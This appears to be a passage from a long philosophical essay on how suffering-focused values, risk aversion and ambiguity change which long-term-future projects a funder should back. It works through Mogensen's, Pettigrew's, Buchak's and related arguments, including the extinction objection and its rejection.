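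On these views, even a small share of suffering can greatly reduce a future's value. Imagine a future in which 99% of beings are very happy and 1% suffer just as intensely. If suffering counts *w* times as much as equally intense happiness, this future has 98% of the value it would have if everyone were happy when *w* = 1, 49% when *w* = 50, and none when *w* = 99.

### Suffering that nothing can offset

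Some people think that no amount of happiness for others could make up for the worst suffering. *The weight of suffering* (Mogensen 2022) derives this conclusion from two claims that many people find plausible. The first is that ten billion people living long lives of agony would be worse than any number of people whose lives are barely not worth living. The second is that adding happy people to the world, however many, would be bad overall if we also added enough people whose lives are barely not worth living.

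The argument needs three background assumptions. We can rank any two populations; if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C; and people who are unaffected by a choice don't change which option is better. It then has two steps:

1. Suppose that one tortured life were no worse than some number *k* of barely bad lives. Then two tortured lives would be no worse than 2*k* barely bad ones, and ten billion would be no worse than ten billion times *k*. This contradicts the first claim, so a single tortured life must be worse than any number of barely bad lives.
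2. By the second claim, enough barely bad lives would outweigh any group of happy people. One tortured life is worse still, so it also outweighs them, however many there are and however happy they may be.

Readers sometimes reach the same view through Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a blissful city whose happiness depends on keeping one child in misery. Mogensen doubts that the story supports it. The people who walk away don't help the child, so they seem to be refusing to take part in a wrong. It would be much less obvious that we should help if the child lived in a distant country, the city had done nothing to cause the misery, and helping would destroy the city.

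Mogensen doesn't endorse the conclusion, and thinks its most serious problem is that it appears to favour extinction, because at least one tortured life seems certain to occur if humanity continues. Reserving the rule for suffering so extreme that nobody may ever experience it would avoid this only if each person's chance of such suffering were extraordinarily small, since by one estimate the expected number of future people is 10^28. Giving up the assumption that all populations can be ranked doesn't help much. The rule could then apply only above some number of tortured lives, such as ten billion, but that is still a tiny fraction of 10^28.

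Rejecting one of the two main claims works better. Someone who rejects the first can accept that enough barely bad lives would be worse than ten billion lives of agony. The alternative is to reject the second and hold that some lives are so good, perhaps because they are meaningful or autonomous, that they justify any number of barely bad ones. Both options are uncomfortable, but neither is obviously worse than thinking that one tortured life outweighs a galaxy of happy ones. If nothing can offset a tortured life, it is also hard to explain why we should ever accept even a tiny chance of one in return for great benefits.

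The most extreme view gives happiness no positive value. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, defends it by introspection, claiming that what we call pleasure is relief from discomfort and that no experience is better than neutral. Most people would say they have had experiences that were better than neutral. Knutsson thinks this disagreement is partly about what to call such experiences and doubts that further argument can do much to resolve it. If happiness has no positive value, the running example has no upside, so *F* is −0.02, downside work gains 0.008, and upside work gains nothing.

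### The objection that such views favour ending the world

If suffering matters this much, killing everyone painlessly might seem right. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised this problem for his own theory in 1955. R. N. Smart used it in 1958 against negative utilitarianism, the theory that we should do whatever minimises suffering. It is still the best-known objection to that theory. *From The Decrease of Suffering to The Destruction of The World* (Tabatabaei, 2026) reassesses it.

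Knutsson replies that symmetric utilitarianism has the same problem. It would justify killing everyone, even in a paradise without suffering, if slightly happier beings would take their place. Knutsson finds this harder to excuse than killing to prevent agony. The comparison shows that the objection isn't a good reason to prefer symmetric to negative utilitarianism. Someone who finds both conclusions monstrous can still reject both theories.

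A better reply separates how good an outcome is from what we may do to bring it about. A person can think that an empty world would be better and also think that murder is wrong whatever it achieves, a limit philosophers call a side constraint. Mogensen notes that the view that some suffering can't be offset is only about which populations are better, and that we may have strong reasons to preserve humanity that are unrelated to adding up wellbeing. Some utilitarians try to reach the same result by arguing that following strict rules against killing usually leads to better outcomes. Knutsson rejects this version because it still implies that killing everyone would be right if it really did have the best results.

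In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) revises the theory of value to avoid implying a duty to end all sentient life. The revised theory is about the frustration of needs, including the need not to suffer.

An attempt to end the world would also probably increase suffering. If only humans died, wild animals would go on suffering with nobody to help them. Even if all sentient life on Earth died, it could evolve again, and whoever took our place in space, whether aliens or an AI, might cause more suffering than we would. These points make the objection less pressing in practice, but they depend on facts that could turn out differently.

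Advocates of downside-focused views generally say that nobody should increase the risk of extinction, and their more dependable reason is the need for cooperation. Nearly everyone wants humanity to continue, and people who want to reduce suffering need help from others. If they became a threat to everyone else, they would lose that help and make it harder for anyone to act on their concerns. They can achieve more by asking for protections that require little sacrifice from others, such as safeguards for digital minds. Some also argue that a person who betrays others for the sake of their own values should expect people who reason similarly to do the same.

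Side constraints and cooperation rule out hostile acts, but they don't require every grant to go toward preventing extinction. A funder with *w* = 10 can refuse to do anything that makes extinction more likely, support other people's efforts to prevent it, and still spend their own money on preventing futures worse than nothing.

### When you aren't sure which view is right

Few people are certain of any of these views, and people differ in how seriously they take the negative ones. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* disputes the claim that philosophers don't support negative views, and names several who do. If we are unsure, we need a way to combine the implications of different views, and the choice of method can matter as much as the probabilities we assign to the views.

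A funder who is unsure whether *w* should be 1 or 100 has to pick one of the three changes in the running example. At *w* = 1, removing all near-zero risk gains 0.02, downside work gains 0.01 and upside work gains 0.03. At *w* = 100, the figures are −0.376, 0.802 and 0.03. The table shows the probability the funder must give *w* = 100 before each method ranks downside work above upside work.

| Method | Probability of *w* = 100 needed |
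| --- | --- |
| Average the gains, assuming a unit of happiness matters equally on both views | 2.5% |
| Follow whichever view is more likely | 50% |
| Rescale each view so that its scores are equally spread out, then average | 61% |
| Average the gains, assuming a unit of suffering matters equally on both views | 72% |

The two averaging methods differ only in how they compare the views. We can describe *w* = 100 as the view that suffering matters 100 times more than a symmetric utilitarian thinks, or that happiness matters 100 times less. These descriptions are equivalent within the view, but when we compare it with other views, the first makes the stakes at *w* = 100 enormous and the second makes them small. On the first description, giving the view a probability of just over 5% is enough to make survival-focused work harmful in expectation. If the alternative view is that nothing can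 offset extreme suffering, any probability above zero is enough.

Following the more likely view avoids comparing the stakes, but it ignores a 49% chance of being badly wrong. Rescaling, which MacAskill examined in a doctoral thesis as "variance voting", gives the views equal influence however large their numbers are. But the resulting ranking depends on which options are listed, so adding a fourth project could change the order of the first three.

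Another approach is to imagine a parliament in which each view has seats in proportion to its probability and the delegates bargain. If *w* = 100 has a 10% probability, its delegates can't win a vote, but they care far more about bad futures than about anything else. They might support the majority's upside projects in exchange for a share of the money or for precautions against the worst outcomes. In this example, both groups prefer upside work to survival-focused work, so neither has a reason to choose survival-focused work, though real projects may differ in cost and in how much they achieve. A parliament usually gives minority views some influence without letting them take over. But nobody has settled how the delegates should bargain, and a rule that allows threats could produce a very different budget from one that allows only trade.

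## Allowing for aversion to risk

Every sum so far has weighted each future by its probability. Many people would give the worst outcomes more weight than that, as they do when they pay more for insurance than they expect to get back. This risk aversion is separate from the suffering weight *w*, which determines how bad a future is even if that future is certain. Risk aversion matters only when the outcome is uncertain, and a person can have it while counting happiness and suffering equally.

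### Risk-weighted expected utility

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, describes Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species, however many she has seen before. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she will see 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has, and she thinks the two are equally likely. The second reserve has the higher expected value, 50 against 49, but Pettigrew thinks Sheila could rationally choose the certain 49.

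The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that allows this, called risk-weighted expected utility (REU). It adds a third ingredient to values and probabilities: a risk function *r*, which turns each probability into a weight. List the possible outcomes from the worst, *u*₁, to the best, *u*ₙ, and let *P*₂ be the chance of getting at least *u*₂, and so on. Then

REU = *u*₁ + *r*(*P*₂) × (*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *r*(*P*₃) × (*u*₃ − *u*₂) + … + *r*(*P*ₙ) × (*u*ₙ − *u*ₙ₋₁)

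The sum starts from the worst outcome, since things will go at least that well, and then adds each possible improvement multiplied by *r*(*p*), where *p* is the chance of getting it. The risk function *r* rises from *r*(0) = 0 to *r*(1) = 1 and never falls in between. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected value. A convenient family of risk functions is *r*(*p*) = *p*^*k*, where a *k* above 1 means aversion to risk. The risky reserve is worth 100 × 0.5^*k* to Sheila, so a *k* of 1.03 is enough to make her prefer the certain 49. At *k* = 2, the risky reserve is worth only 25 to her.

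When *k* = 2, the formula gives the average result of drawing twice from the gamble and keeping the worse draw. Sheila would draw 100 species both times in a quarter of cases, which is where the 25 comes from. At *k* = 3, she would keep the worst of three draws.

In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) suggests that people can reasonably care about the worse half of the possibilities five times as much as the better half, but not much more. That limit corresponds to a *k* of about 2.6; at *k* = 2, the worse half counts three times as much. Buchak considers it unreasonable to look only at the worst case, because doing so gives no weight to the chance of something better.

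The best-known evidence that people choose this way comes from a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, which *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2024) also uses. Most people would take $1 million for certain over a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But most would also take a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so no way of valuing the money makes both answers maximise expected value. Risk-weighting can allow both, because removing that 89% chance changes where each prize ranks.

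A defender of expected value can reply that someone who gives up a certain million and gets nothing will also feel terrible regret, which makes that outcome worse than having no money. If regret explains the choice, the puzzle gives little support to risk aversion about the long-run future, where a funder's regret is a tiny part of what is at stake.

### Pettigrew's argument

Pettigrew applied the theory to a donor who wants to improve the long-run future and who gives equal weight to human happiness and suffering, and none to anything else. One unit of value is a year of human life at an extraordinary level of happiness. The best future has ten billion people living like that for a billion years, and the worst has as many people suffering just as intensely.

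| Future | Value | Current probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 10^5 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10^11 | Almost 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10^7 |

The donor can do nothing, give to a "Happy Future Fund" that lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 10^5, or give to an imaginary "Quiet End Foundation" that works towards a painless end for humanity and raises the chance of extinction by the same amount. The chances of the other three futures grow or shrink in proportion.

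By expected value, the Happy Future Fund is easily the best. The donation adds about a billion years of extraordinary happiness, whereas saving a hundred young children from a fatal disease would add about 7,000 years of ordinary life. But Pettigrew finds that the ranking reverses for any *k* above 1.5, with the Quiet End Foundation first and the Happy Future Fund last.

The turning point is easy to derive. The happy and miserable futures are equally far from zero, and the donation makes each of them more likely by the same small fraction, *d*. Two weights then decide the matter:

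1. The happy future is the best outcome, so its weight is (10^−5)^*k*. The donation raises this by about *k* × *d* × (10^−5)^*k*.
2. The miserable future is the worst outcome, so its weight is 1 − (1 − 10^−7)^*k*, or about *k* × 10^−7. The donation raises this by about *k* × *d* × 10^−7.

Both expressions contain *k* × *d*, so it cancels. The donation helps only if (10^−5)^*k* is greater than 10^−7, which means that *k* must be less than ln(10^−7) / ln(10^−5) = 7/5 = 1.4. (The mediocre future also becomes slightly more likely, which moves the turning point to about 1.41.)

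Most of the reversal comes from discounting the happy future. At *k* = 1.5, its chance of 1 in 100,000 counts as only 1 in 32 million, while the miserable future's weight rises only from 1 in ten million to 1.5 in ten million. The result therefore depends on the assumption that a long happy future is very unlikely. If its chance were one in ten, and the miserable future were still a hundred times less likely, the turning point would be *k* = 3, which is beyond Buchak's limit.

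Pettigrew finds that the result holds whatever the starting probability of extinction, and for much larger and smaller donations. Counting animals and digital minds doesn't change it either, since this adds to the possible misery as well as to the possible happiness. The result is more fragile if a good future also contains things like great art and science, whose absence from a miserable future isn't a further harm. At *k* = 1.5, the usual order returns if these make the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable, but at *k* = 1.6 even eight times isn't enough.

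Pettigrew intends this as a challenge to longtermists, not as advice to act on. Longtermists often combine a theory of value with a decision rule and then follow whatever recommendation results. Pettigrew expects many readers to conclude that one of the longtermists' assumptions about value or ethics must be wrong, but is undecided about the right conclusion and hopes that nobody will redirect their donations because of the paper.

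The strangest feature of Pettigrew's model is its narrow list of options. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) point out in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* that someone who fears a long miserable future can work on its causes directly, for example by trying to prevent permanent totalitarianism. In the model, a donation to the Quiet End Foundation raises the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and lowers the chance of the miserable future by only about one in a trillion. A project that achieved the same reduction by making the mediocre future more likely, rather than extinction, would be better on any attitude to risk. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that any realistic way of hastening extinction would involve violence or disaster, which would probably make a miserable future more likely. The limits on killing that apply to downside-focused views also apply here.

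Pettigrew considered a version in which both charities spend some of the money on improving whatever future there is. At *k* = 1.5, a modest improvement is enough to put the Happy Future Fund ahead, but at *k* = 2 the improvement must be very large. Neither charity in that version works only on making the miserable future less likely, as downside work does.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also found a case in which risk-weighting gives odd advice about waiting. Suppose there is a 30% chance that every civilisation becomes a dystopia, worth −100 per planet, and a 70% chance that every civilisation becomes a utopia, worth 100. At *k* = 2, one planet's future is worth (0.51 × −100) + (0.49 × 100) = −2, so a risk-averse person would rather that planet had no civilisation. A second planet is about to develop one. If our own civilisation ends now, it cannot affect the second planet, and the prospect is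 worth −2. If our civilisation waits, there is a 50% chance that technology will let it prevent the second civilisation before ending itself. A risk-averse person ought to see that as an improvement, but the formula gives −15.5. Adding a middle outcome, in which neither planet has a civilisation, cuts the weight on utopia from 0.49 to 0.12, while the weight on dystopia falls only from 0.51 to 0.28. Anyone who uses risk-weighting should therefore be careful about applying it to arguments for keeping options open.

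### The running example at *k* = 2

The running example has much less extreme numbers than Pettigrew's model. From worst to best, its futures are worth −0.2, 0, 0.05 and 0.8, and the chances of doing at least that well are 100%, 92%, 72% and 8%. If we take these probabilities as known and set *k* = 2,

REU = −0.2 + (0.92² × 0.2) + (0.72² × 0.05) + (0.08² × 0.75) = −0.2 + 0.16928 + 0.02592 + 0.0048 = 0

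The next table shows the same sum as a weight for each future.

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight at *k* = 2 | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Great | +0.8 | 8% | 0.64% | +0.0051 |
| Mediocre | +0.05 | 64% | 51.2% | +0.0256 |
| Near zero | 0 | 20% | 32.8% | 0 |
| Bad | −0.2 | 8% | 15.4% | −0.0307 |
| Total | | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The bad future gets a weight almost twice its probability, and the great future gets less than a tenth of its probability. This lowers the value of the whole prospect from 0.08 to exactly 0. As far as the long run is concerned, a funder with this attitude to risk would be indifferent between the future we face and certain extinction.

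This funder still has a reason to support survival-focused work, because raising *S* helps. One more percentage point of survival makes the future more likely to be at least mediocre, which adds about 0.00065, and more likely to be great, which adds 0.00012. It also makes the bad future more likely, which subtracts 0.00037. The net gain is about 0.0004, compared with 0.001 by expected value.

The two results are consistent because they answer different questions. If the three surviving futures keep their proportions, the prospect at *k* = 2 is worth 0.05*S*² − 0.04*S*. This is zero when *S* is 0 or 0.8 and negative in between, with its lowest point at 0.4. For a funder who starts from 0.8, any increase in *S* improves the prospect. For one who thinks *S* is below 0.4, a small increase makes it slightly worse, even though an increase all the way to 1 would make it better.

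The attitude to risk also changes the order of the three kinds of work.

| *k* | Value of the whole prospect | Remove all near-zero risk | Move 5 points from bad to mediocre | Move 5 points from mediocre to great |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (expected value) | 0.080 | +0.020 | +0.010 | +0.030 |
| 1.5 | 0.024 | +0.013 | +0.014 | +0.014 |
| 2 | 0 | +0.010 | +0.018 | +0.006 |
| 2.5 | −0.014 | +0.009 | +0.021 | +0.002 |

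At *k* = 2, the ranking by expected value is reversed: downside work gains 0.018, removing all near-zero risk gains 0.010, and upside work gains 0.006. Upside work loses the most because it raises the chance of the best outcome, which a risk-averse funder discounts heavily. Downside work and upside work gain the same amount at a *k* of about 1.5, where Sheila would accept a little over 35 guaranteed birds in place of the gamble. Many people are at least that cautious with their own prospects.

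Survival-focused work does better here than in Pettigrew's model because the mediocre future matters more. In that model it is worth a hundred-millionth of the best future, so the result depends almost entirely on the two extremes. In the running example it is worth a sixteenth of the great future and is the most likely result of surviving. If it were worth 0 instead of 0.05, removing all near-zero risk would still gain 0.012 by expected value, but at *k* = 2 it would lose 0.004. A risk-averse funder therefore needs to know whether ordinary surviving futures are good enough to matter, and the probability of great ones makes much less difference.

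Moderate risk aversion also adds to the effect of a moderate suffering weight. By expected value, the gain from removing all near-zero risk disappears at *w* = 6, but at *k* = 2 it disappears at a *w* of about 2.4. Someone who holds both views mildly can therefore end up with much the same priorities as someone who holds one of them strongly.

### Must we adopt other people's caution?

A funder who is not averse to risk could ignore the table above and maximise expected value. Buchak and Pettigrew argue that this may be wrong when other people bear the consequences. Buchak's "Risk Principle" requires anyone who decides for another person to use that person's attitude to risk if they know it, and otherwise to assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. We don't know how people in the distant future will feel about risk, so we should be very cautious on their behalf.

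Buchak applies this to climate policy. In a simplified example, unrestricted industry gives future people a 95% chance of a benefit worth 500 and a 5% chance of a disaster worth −10,000. Limits on emissions remove the benefit but cut the chance of disaster to 1%. Unrestricted industry has the higher expected value, at −25 compared with −100 for the limits. At *k* = 2.5 the limits are better, at about −248 compared with −764 for unrestricted industry.

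Pettigrew defends a weaker principle with a story about eight roped climbers. The leader must decide whether to continue up a dangerous slope and can't consult the others. Five of them would want to continue and three would want to turn back, although all eight agree on the odds and on how much they value the summit and fear injury. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because when a decision could harm a group, we should combine the members' attitudes to risk and give extra weight to the cautious ones. Most people today are averse to risk, and future people probably will be too, so on this principle even a risk-neutral donor should choose as a cautious person would.

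Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a simpler rule explains the case of the climbers: don't expose people to serious danger without their consent. This rule also fits cases where a duty to adopt people's caution would give the wrong answer. A surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing how that patient feels about risk in general. And if an attitude to risk is only a person's way of pursuing goals, and not part of what is good for that person, an outsider has little reason to adopt it. Elected representatives and legal guardians may have such a reason, but a private foundation has neither role.

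Future people create a further difficulty, because our choices affect who will exist and how cautious they will be. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a woman who could have a child in her twenties, with equal chances of a very happy life and a very unhappy one, or a different child in her thirties, who would certainly have a fairly good life. The first child would grow up cautious and the second would grow up bold. Whichever child she has, she should have had the other, judged by that child's attitude to risk. Decisions about AI will shape future people's temperaments far more than one parent's timing could, particularly if some are digital minds whose designers choose how cautious they are.

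Mogensen objects that Pettigrew's method doesn't really respect anyone's attitude to risk. It combines people's attitudes into one risk function and applies that to everyone's total welfare. Suppose Afryea and Beom-seok both make the usual choices in Allais's puzzle. One policy gives each the option they prefer: the certain million for Afryea and the 10% chance of $5 million for Beom-seok. Another policy gives each the option they like less. Mogensen arranges the lottery tickets so that, whichever ticket comes up, the two policies produce the same winnings and differ only in who gets what. Their total welfare is therefore always the same under both policies, so Pettigrew's method ranks the policies equally, even though both people prefer the first.

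Pettigrew replied in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) that we have to justify our choice of risk function to the people affected, but not every decision we make with it. The same problem arises for probabilities. Two reasonable people can disagree, on the same evidence, about the chance that a stock index will rise, and utilitarianism doesn't specify whose probability someone acting for them should use. A utilitarian could choose a probability, or a risk function, that everyone can accept and use it to maximise total welfare. The people affected may still all prefer another option, because each is considering their own welfare while the decision-maker is considering everyone's.

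Mogensen finds this unconvincing. If Afryea and Beom-seok ask why they got the policy that neither wanted, saying that it ranked best under their shared attitude to risk doesn't answer them. The policy they both preferred ranked equally well, and the two policies would have tied under any other attitude too.

Looking at each person's own prospects would avoid this problem, but it fails for the long-run future. Most future people will exist only if events go a certain way, and Mogensen argues that a person has no level of welfare at all in outcomes where they don't exist. One could instead score each possible population separately, assuming that it exists, and then risk-weight the scores. This method also fails in an example Mogensen gives, where adding one person with a life worth living, and changing nothing else, lowers the result from 6.67 to 4.56.

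These replies allow a funder who finds risk aversion reasonable to act on it, but they remove most of the reason for anyone else to do so. Pettigrew's conclusion about donors who are themselves risk-averse doesn't depend on deferring to other people.

### Aversion to making no difference

Funders who call themselves risk-averse often mean that they don't want their money to be wasted. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this from aversion to bad outcomes. In its example, Evie has $1,000 to give and believes that reducing extinction risk has the highest expected value. But the chance that her gift would prevent extinction is perhaps one in a trillion trillion, so she gives to a health charity that is much more likely to help someone. Her choice reduces the risk that her gift has no effect, but not the risk that the world goes badly.

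The two kinds of aversion can lead to opposite choices between grants. Suppose one grant will almost certainly make life a little better for the first digital minds, and another has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a galaxy full of misery. Someone averse to bad outcomes has an extra reason to choose the second, while someone averse to making no difference will choose the first and will also tend to avoid survival-focused work, for the same reason as Evie.

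Greaves and colleagues argue that this second attitude conflicts with wanting the world to be better. In one of their examples, if the donor does nothing, the world's value depends on a fair coin and will be 10 on heads and 0 on tails.

| | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | Slightly more than 20 |

Option A adds 10 whichever way the coin lands. Option B adds nothing on heads and slightly more than 20 on tails, so a donor who is averse to making no difference prefers A. But the world's total value is equally likely to be 10 or 20 under A, and equally likely to be 10 or slightly more than 20 under B. B therefore stochastically dominates A, meaning that it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any level of value and a better chance of reaching some. Nobody who cared only about the state of the world would choose A, and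 a donor who applies risk-weighted expected utility to the state of the world would choose B at any *k*.

The same attitude can lead a group of funders to a result that is certain to be worse. Suppose Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project, which saves two lives but causes a small amount of harm, or a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. The risky projects are linked so that exactly one will succeed. If both choose the risky project, they save four lives and cause no harm. But each wants to be sure of having an effect, so both choose the safe project. Together they still save four lives, but they also cause harm twice. If every foundation in a field wants visible results from its own grants, the field could make this mistake on a large scale. It would neglect the kind of project that usually fails but would be valuable if just one of twenty attempts succeeded.

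A person might still want to make a difference because it gives their life meaning. Greaves and colleagues don't claim that this is wrong, but the motive is no longer purely benevolent. *Better difference-making views* looks for versions that avoid these problems, for example by no longer comparing every option with inaction. Many of these versions have the drawback that the choice between two projects can depend on whether a third is available. They may also favour long shots even more strongly than expected value does, so they would be little help to someone like Evie.

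### Risks that average out

Another argument is that risk aversion about the state of the world, even if justified, should rarely change what we do. Buchak notes that repeating a gamble makes the total more predictable, so cautious and bold people come to agree about whether to take it. In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson gives the example of a donor who can cure one person of blindness for certain or take a 1% chance of curing 101. At *k* = 2, a single gamble is worth only about 0.01 of the certain cure. But if the donor will face the same choice at least 11 times, with independent results, always taking the gamble is better. At *k* = 4 it takes 55 repetitions, and at *k* = 5 well over 1,000.

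The other risks can differ from the first, and people other than the donor can take them. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, argues that if we are uncertain enough about how much background value there is, many options with higher expected value come to stochastically dominate their rivals, so any sensible attitude to risk favours them. Wilkinson proves a related result, that with enough independent background risk, risk-weighted expected utility ranks any two options with different expected values the same way expected value does.

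The running example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that events elsewhere in the universe, which no grant can influence, add an amount of value that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, independently of how our own future goes. The gains at *k* = 2 then become 0.021 for upside work, 0.015 for removing all near-zero risk and 0.011 for downside work, which restores the expected-value order. If the background ranges from −10 to 10, the gains are 0.029, 0.019 and 0.010, almost the same as without any risk aversion. This happens because, when we draw twice and keep the worse result, a background that varies a great deal usually decides which draw is worse. The worse draw is therefore almost as likely as the better one to include a great future for us.

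Wilkinson nevertheless concludes that background risk does not make risk aversion irrelevant. For any fixed amount of background risk, a risk-averse person and a risk-neutral one will still disagree about some decisions with high enough stakes, and these are the most important ones to get right. More extreme attitudes to risk also take more background risk to cancel out. The stakes of the long-run future are about as high as stakes can get, and it will happen only once, so nobody can average its outcome with others.

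It also seems odd that the choice between two grants should depend on how well off aliens in distant galaxies are. Someone who thinks those aliens are irrelevant can leave them out and keep the results in the earlier table, but that is hard to justify if what matters is the total amount of good in the universe.

The assumption of independence is easier to challenge. If our future turns out badly because suffering takes few resources to produce, or because threats work, civilisations elsewhere have probably had the same problem. The background risks would then be correlated with ours, so they would make the bad case worse instead of averaging out. That would give a risk-averse funder more reason to put downside work first.

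## Allowing for probabilities that nobody can pin down

The calculations for a risk-averse funder used the probabilities in the running example as if they were known, but nobody knows them. Expert judgements are about as consistent with a 1% chance of a bad future, given survival, as with a 30% chance, and there is even less evidence about how bad that future would be. Decision theorists call uncertainty about the probabilities themselves "ambiguity".

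### An urn with unknown contents

A version of a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961 shows how ambiguity differs from ordinary risk. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A second urn also holds 100 red and black balls, but you know only that between 20 and 80 are red. You win $100 if you draw a red ball. Most people would rather draw from the first urn, and they still would if the prize were for black. No single probability explains both choices, because people who avoid the second urn when betting on red seem to think that fewer than half of its balls are red, yet when they avoid it betting on black they seem to think that more than half are.

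We can describe this person by replacing the single probability with a set. For the second urn, the set contains every chance of red from 20% to 80%, so a bet on red has an expected value of anywhere from $20 to $80. There are three well-known ways to choose with such a set:

- **Maxmin** judges each option by its lowest expected value. The second urn is worth $20 and the first is worth $50.
- **The Hurwicz rule**, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, mixes the lowest and highest values. With a weight of 25% on the highest, the second urn is worth 0.25 × $80 + 0.75 × $20 = $35.
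- **The unanimity rule**, which philosophers call maximality, ranks one option above another only if every probability in the set agrees. It ranks neither urn above the other, but it ranks both above a certain $15.

In the same year, Howard Raiffa replied to Ellsberg that a coin toss removes the ambiguity. If you can choose which colour to bet on and you let a fair coin decide, your chance of winning is exactly 50% whatever the second urn contains. This works because exactly one of the two bets wins, whichever colour is drawn.

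### The running example with ranges

Suppose that the great future keeps its 10% chance given survival, but the bad future's share *b* could be anywhere from 2% to 30%, with the mediocre future taking up the rest. The bad future's value could be anywhere from −0.2 to −1. If *d* is its distance below zero, then

*F* = 0.125 − *b* × (0.05 + *d*)

This ranges from +0.12 in the best case (a 2% share at −0.2) to −0.19 in the worst (a 30% share at −1). Removing all near-zero risk gains 0.2 × *F*, and halving the bad share gains 0.4 × *b* × (0.05 + *d*).

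| Change | Gain in the best case | Gain in the worst case | Equal mix of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove all near-zero risk | +0.024 | −0.038 | −0.007 |
| Halve the bad share | +0.002 | +0.126 | +0.064 |
| Move 5 points from mediocre to great | +0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |

Maxmin ranks downside work first and survival-focused work last, below doing nothing. Under the Hurwicz rule, survival-focused work beats doing nothing only if the best case gets more than about 61% of the weight, and upside work overtakes downside work only above about 77%. Under the unanimity rule, upside work and downside work both beat doing nothing, but neither beats the other. The unanimity rule does not rank survival-focused work against doing nothing, because *F* could be positive or negative.

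Someone who thinks a rational person always has a single probability could average over the ranges instead, but the result depends on how they average. If every share from 2% to 30% and every depth from 0.2 to 1 is equally likely, *F* is about 0.02, and downside work gains more than upside work (0.042 against 0.03). If every doubling is equally likely, so that a share between 2% and 4% is as probable as one between 4% and 8%, *F* is about 0.07, and upside work gains more (0.03 against 0.023). Both methods seem like fair ways to express ignorance, but they lead to different grants.

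### Why upside work never loses here

Upside work gains 0.03 throughout because we fixed the values of the great and mediocre futures and assumed that the project only moves probability from one to the other.

Real projects have more mixed effects. Suppose a campaign for ambitious space settlement moves 5 percentage points of probability from the mediocre future to the great one, but also moves 4 from the mediocre future to the bad one, because careless or cruel people get the same technology. The campaign gains 0.022 in the best case and loses about 0.004 in the worst, so whether it helps depends on which probabilities are used. The example also favours downside work by leaving out its side effects. If halving the bad share also cut the chance of survival by two percentage points, it would do slight harm in the best case.

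The comparison also depends on the sizes of the changes. Upside work beats survival-focused work at every probability in the set only because we assume it moves 5 points. If the same money spent on upside work moved fewer than 4 points, survival-focused work would gain more in the best case.

### Uncertain worlds and uncertain grants

Ambiguity aversion doesn't always favour preventing the worst outcomes. Buchak has also compared three kinds of charity in a world where a terrible event would be worth −100, a wonderful event 100, and anything else about 0. A "steady" charity almost certainly brings a small benefit. "Existential insurance" makes the terrible event one percentage point less likely, and an "existential lottery" makes the wonderful event one percentage point more likely. Each charity adds 1 to expected value.

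Suppose the insurance and the lottery might each change the odds by between zero and two percentage points. Their expected gains then range from 0 to 2, so an ambiguity-averse donor prefers the steady charity to both. Unlike a risk-averse donor, this donor has no reason to prefer the insurance to the lottery.

Nobody knows how well the grant will work in Buchak's example, or how bad the world is in the running example. A funder usually faces both problems. A downside grant that might halve the bad share or achieve nothing has a worst case no better than doing nothing, so maxmin puts upside work first if that work is sure to succeed. If both grants might achieve nothing, maxmin gives no reason to fund either.

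Buchak also asks when an ambiguity-averse donor should split donations between charities. Splitting helps if one charity's chance of success is high whenever the other's is low. In the running example, survival-focused work does best when bad futures are rare and mild, and downside work does best when they are common and severe. If half the money achieves half the effect, splitting a grant evenly between them gains between 0.013 and 0.052. The split grant is therefore better than doing nothing under every probability in the set, while the survival half alone is better under some and worse under others.

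But the value of the future is already ambiguous before anyone makes a grant, and a donor can also reduce that ambiguity. With no grant, the value ranges from −0.152 to 0.096. Halving the bad share narrows this range to between −0.026 and 0.098, while removing all near-zero risk widens it to between −0.19 and 0.12. A funder who follows maxmin, which ranks options by their worst case, would therefore put everything into downside work.

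### Treating ignorance as an even bet

A person who knows nothing about the distant future might also conclude that good and bad outcomes are equally likely. *Axiological Cluelessness* (Kruus, 2025) examines this position. Political forecasts fall towards chance accuracy within about five years, and even population and climate projections rarely extend much beyond a century. Yet estimates of the value of survival assume that people will have good lives for 100 million years or more. If we are entirely ignorant about the balance of good and bad that far ahead, every utopia has an equally plausible dystopia to match it, and the long-run value of survival averages out to zero. Kruus calls this strong axiological cluelessness.

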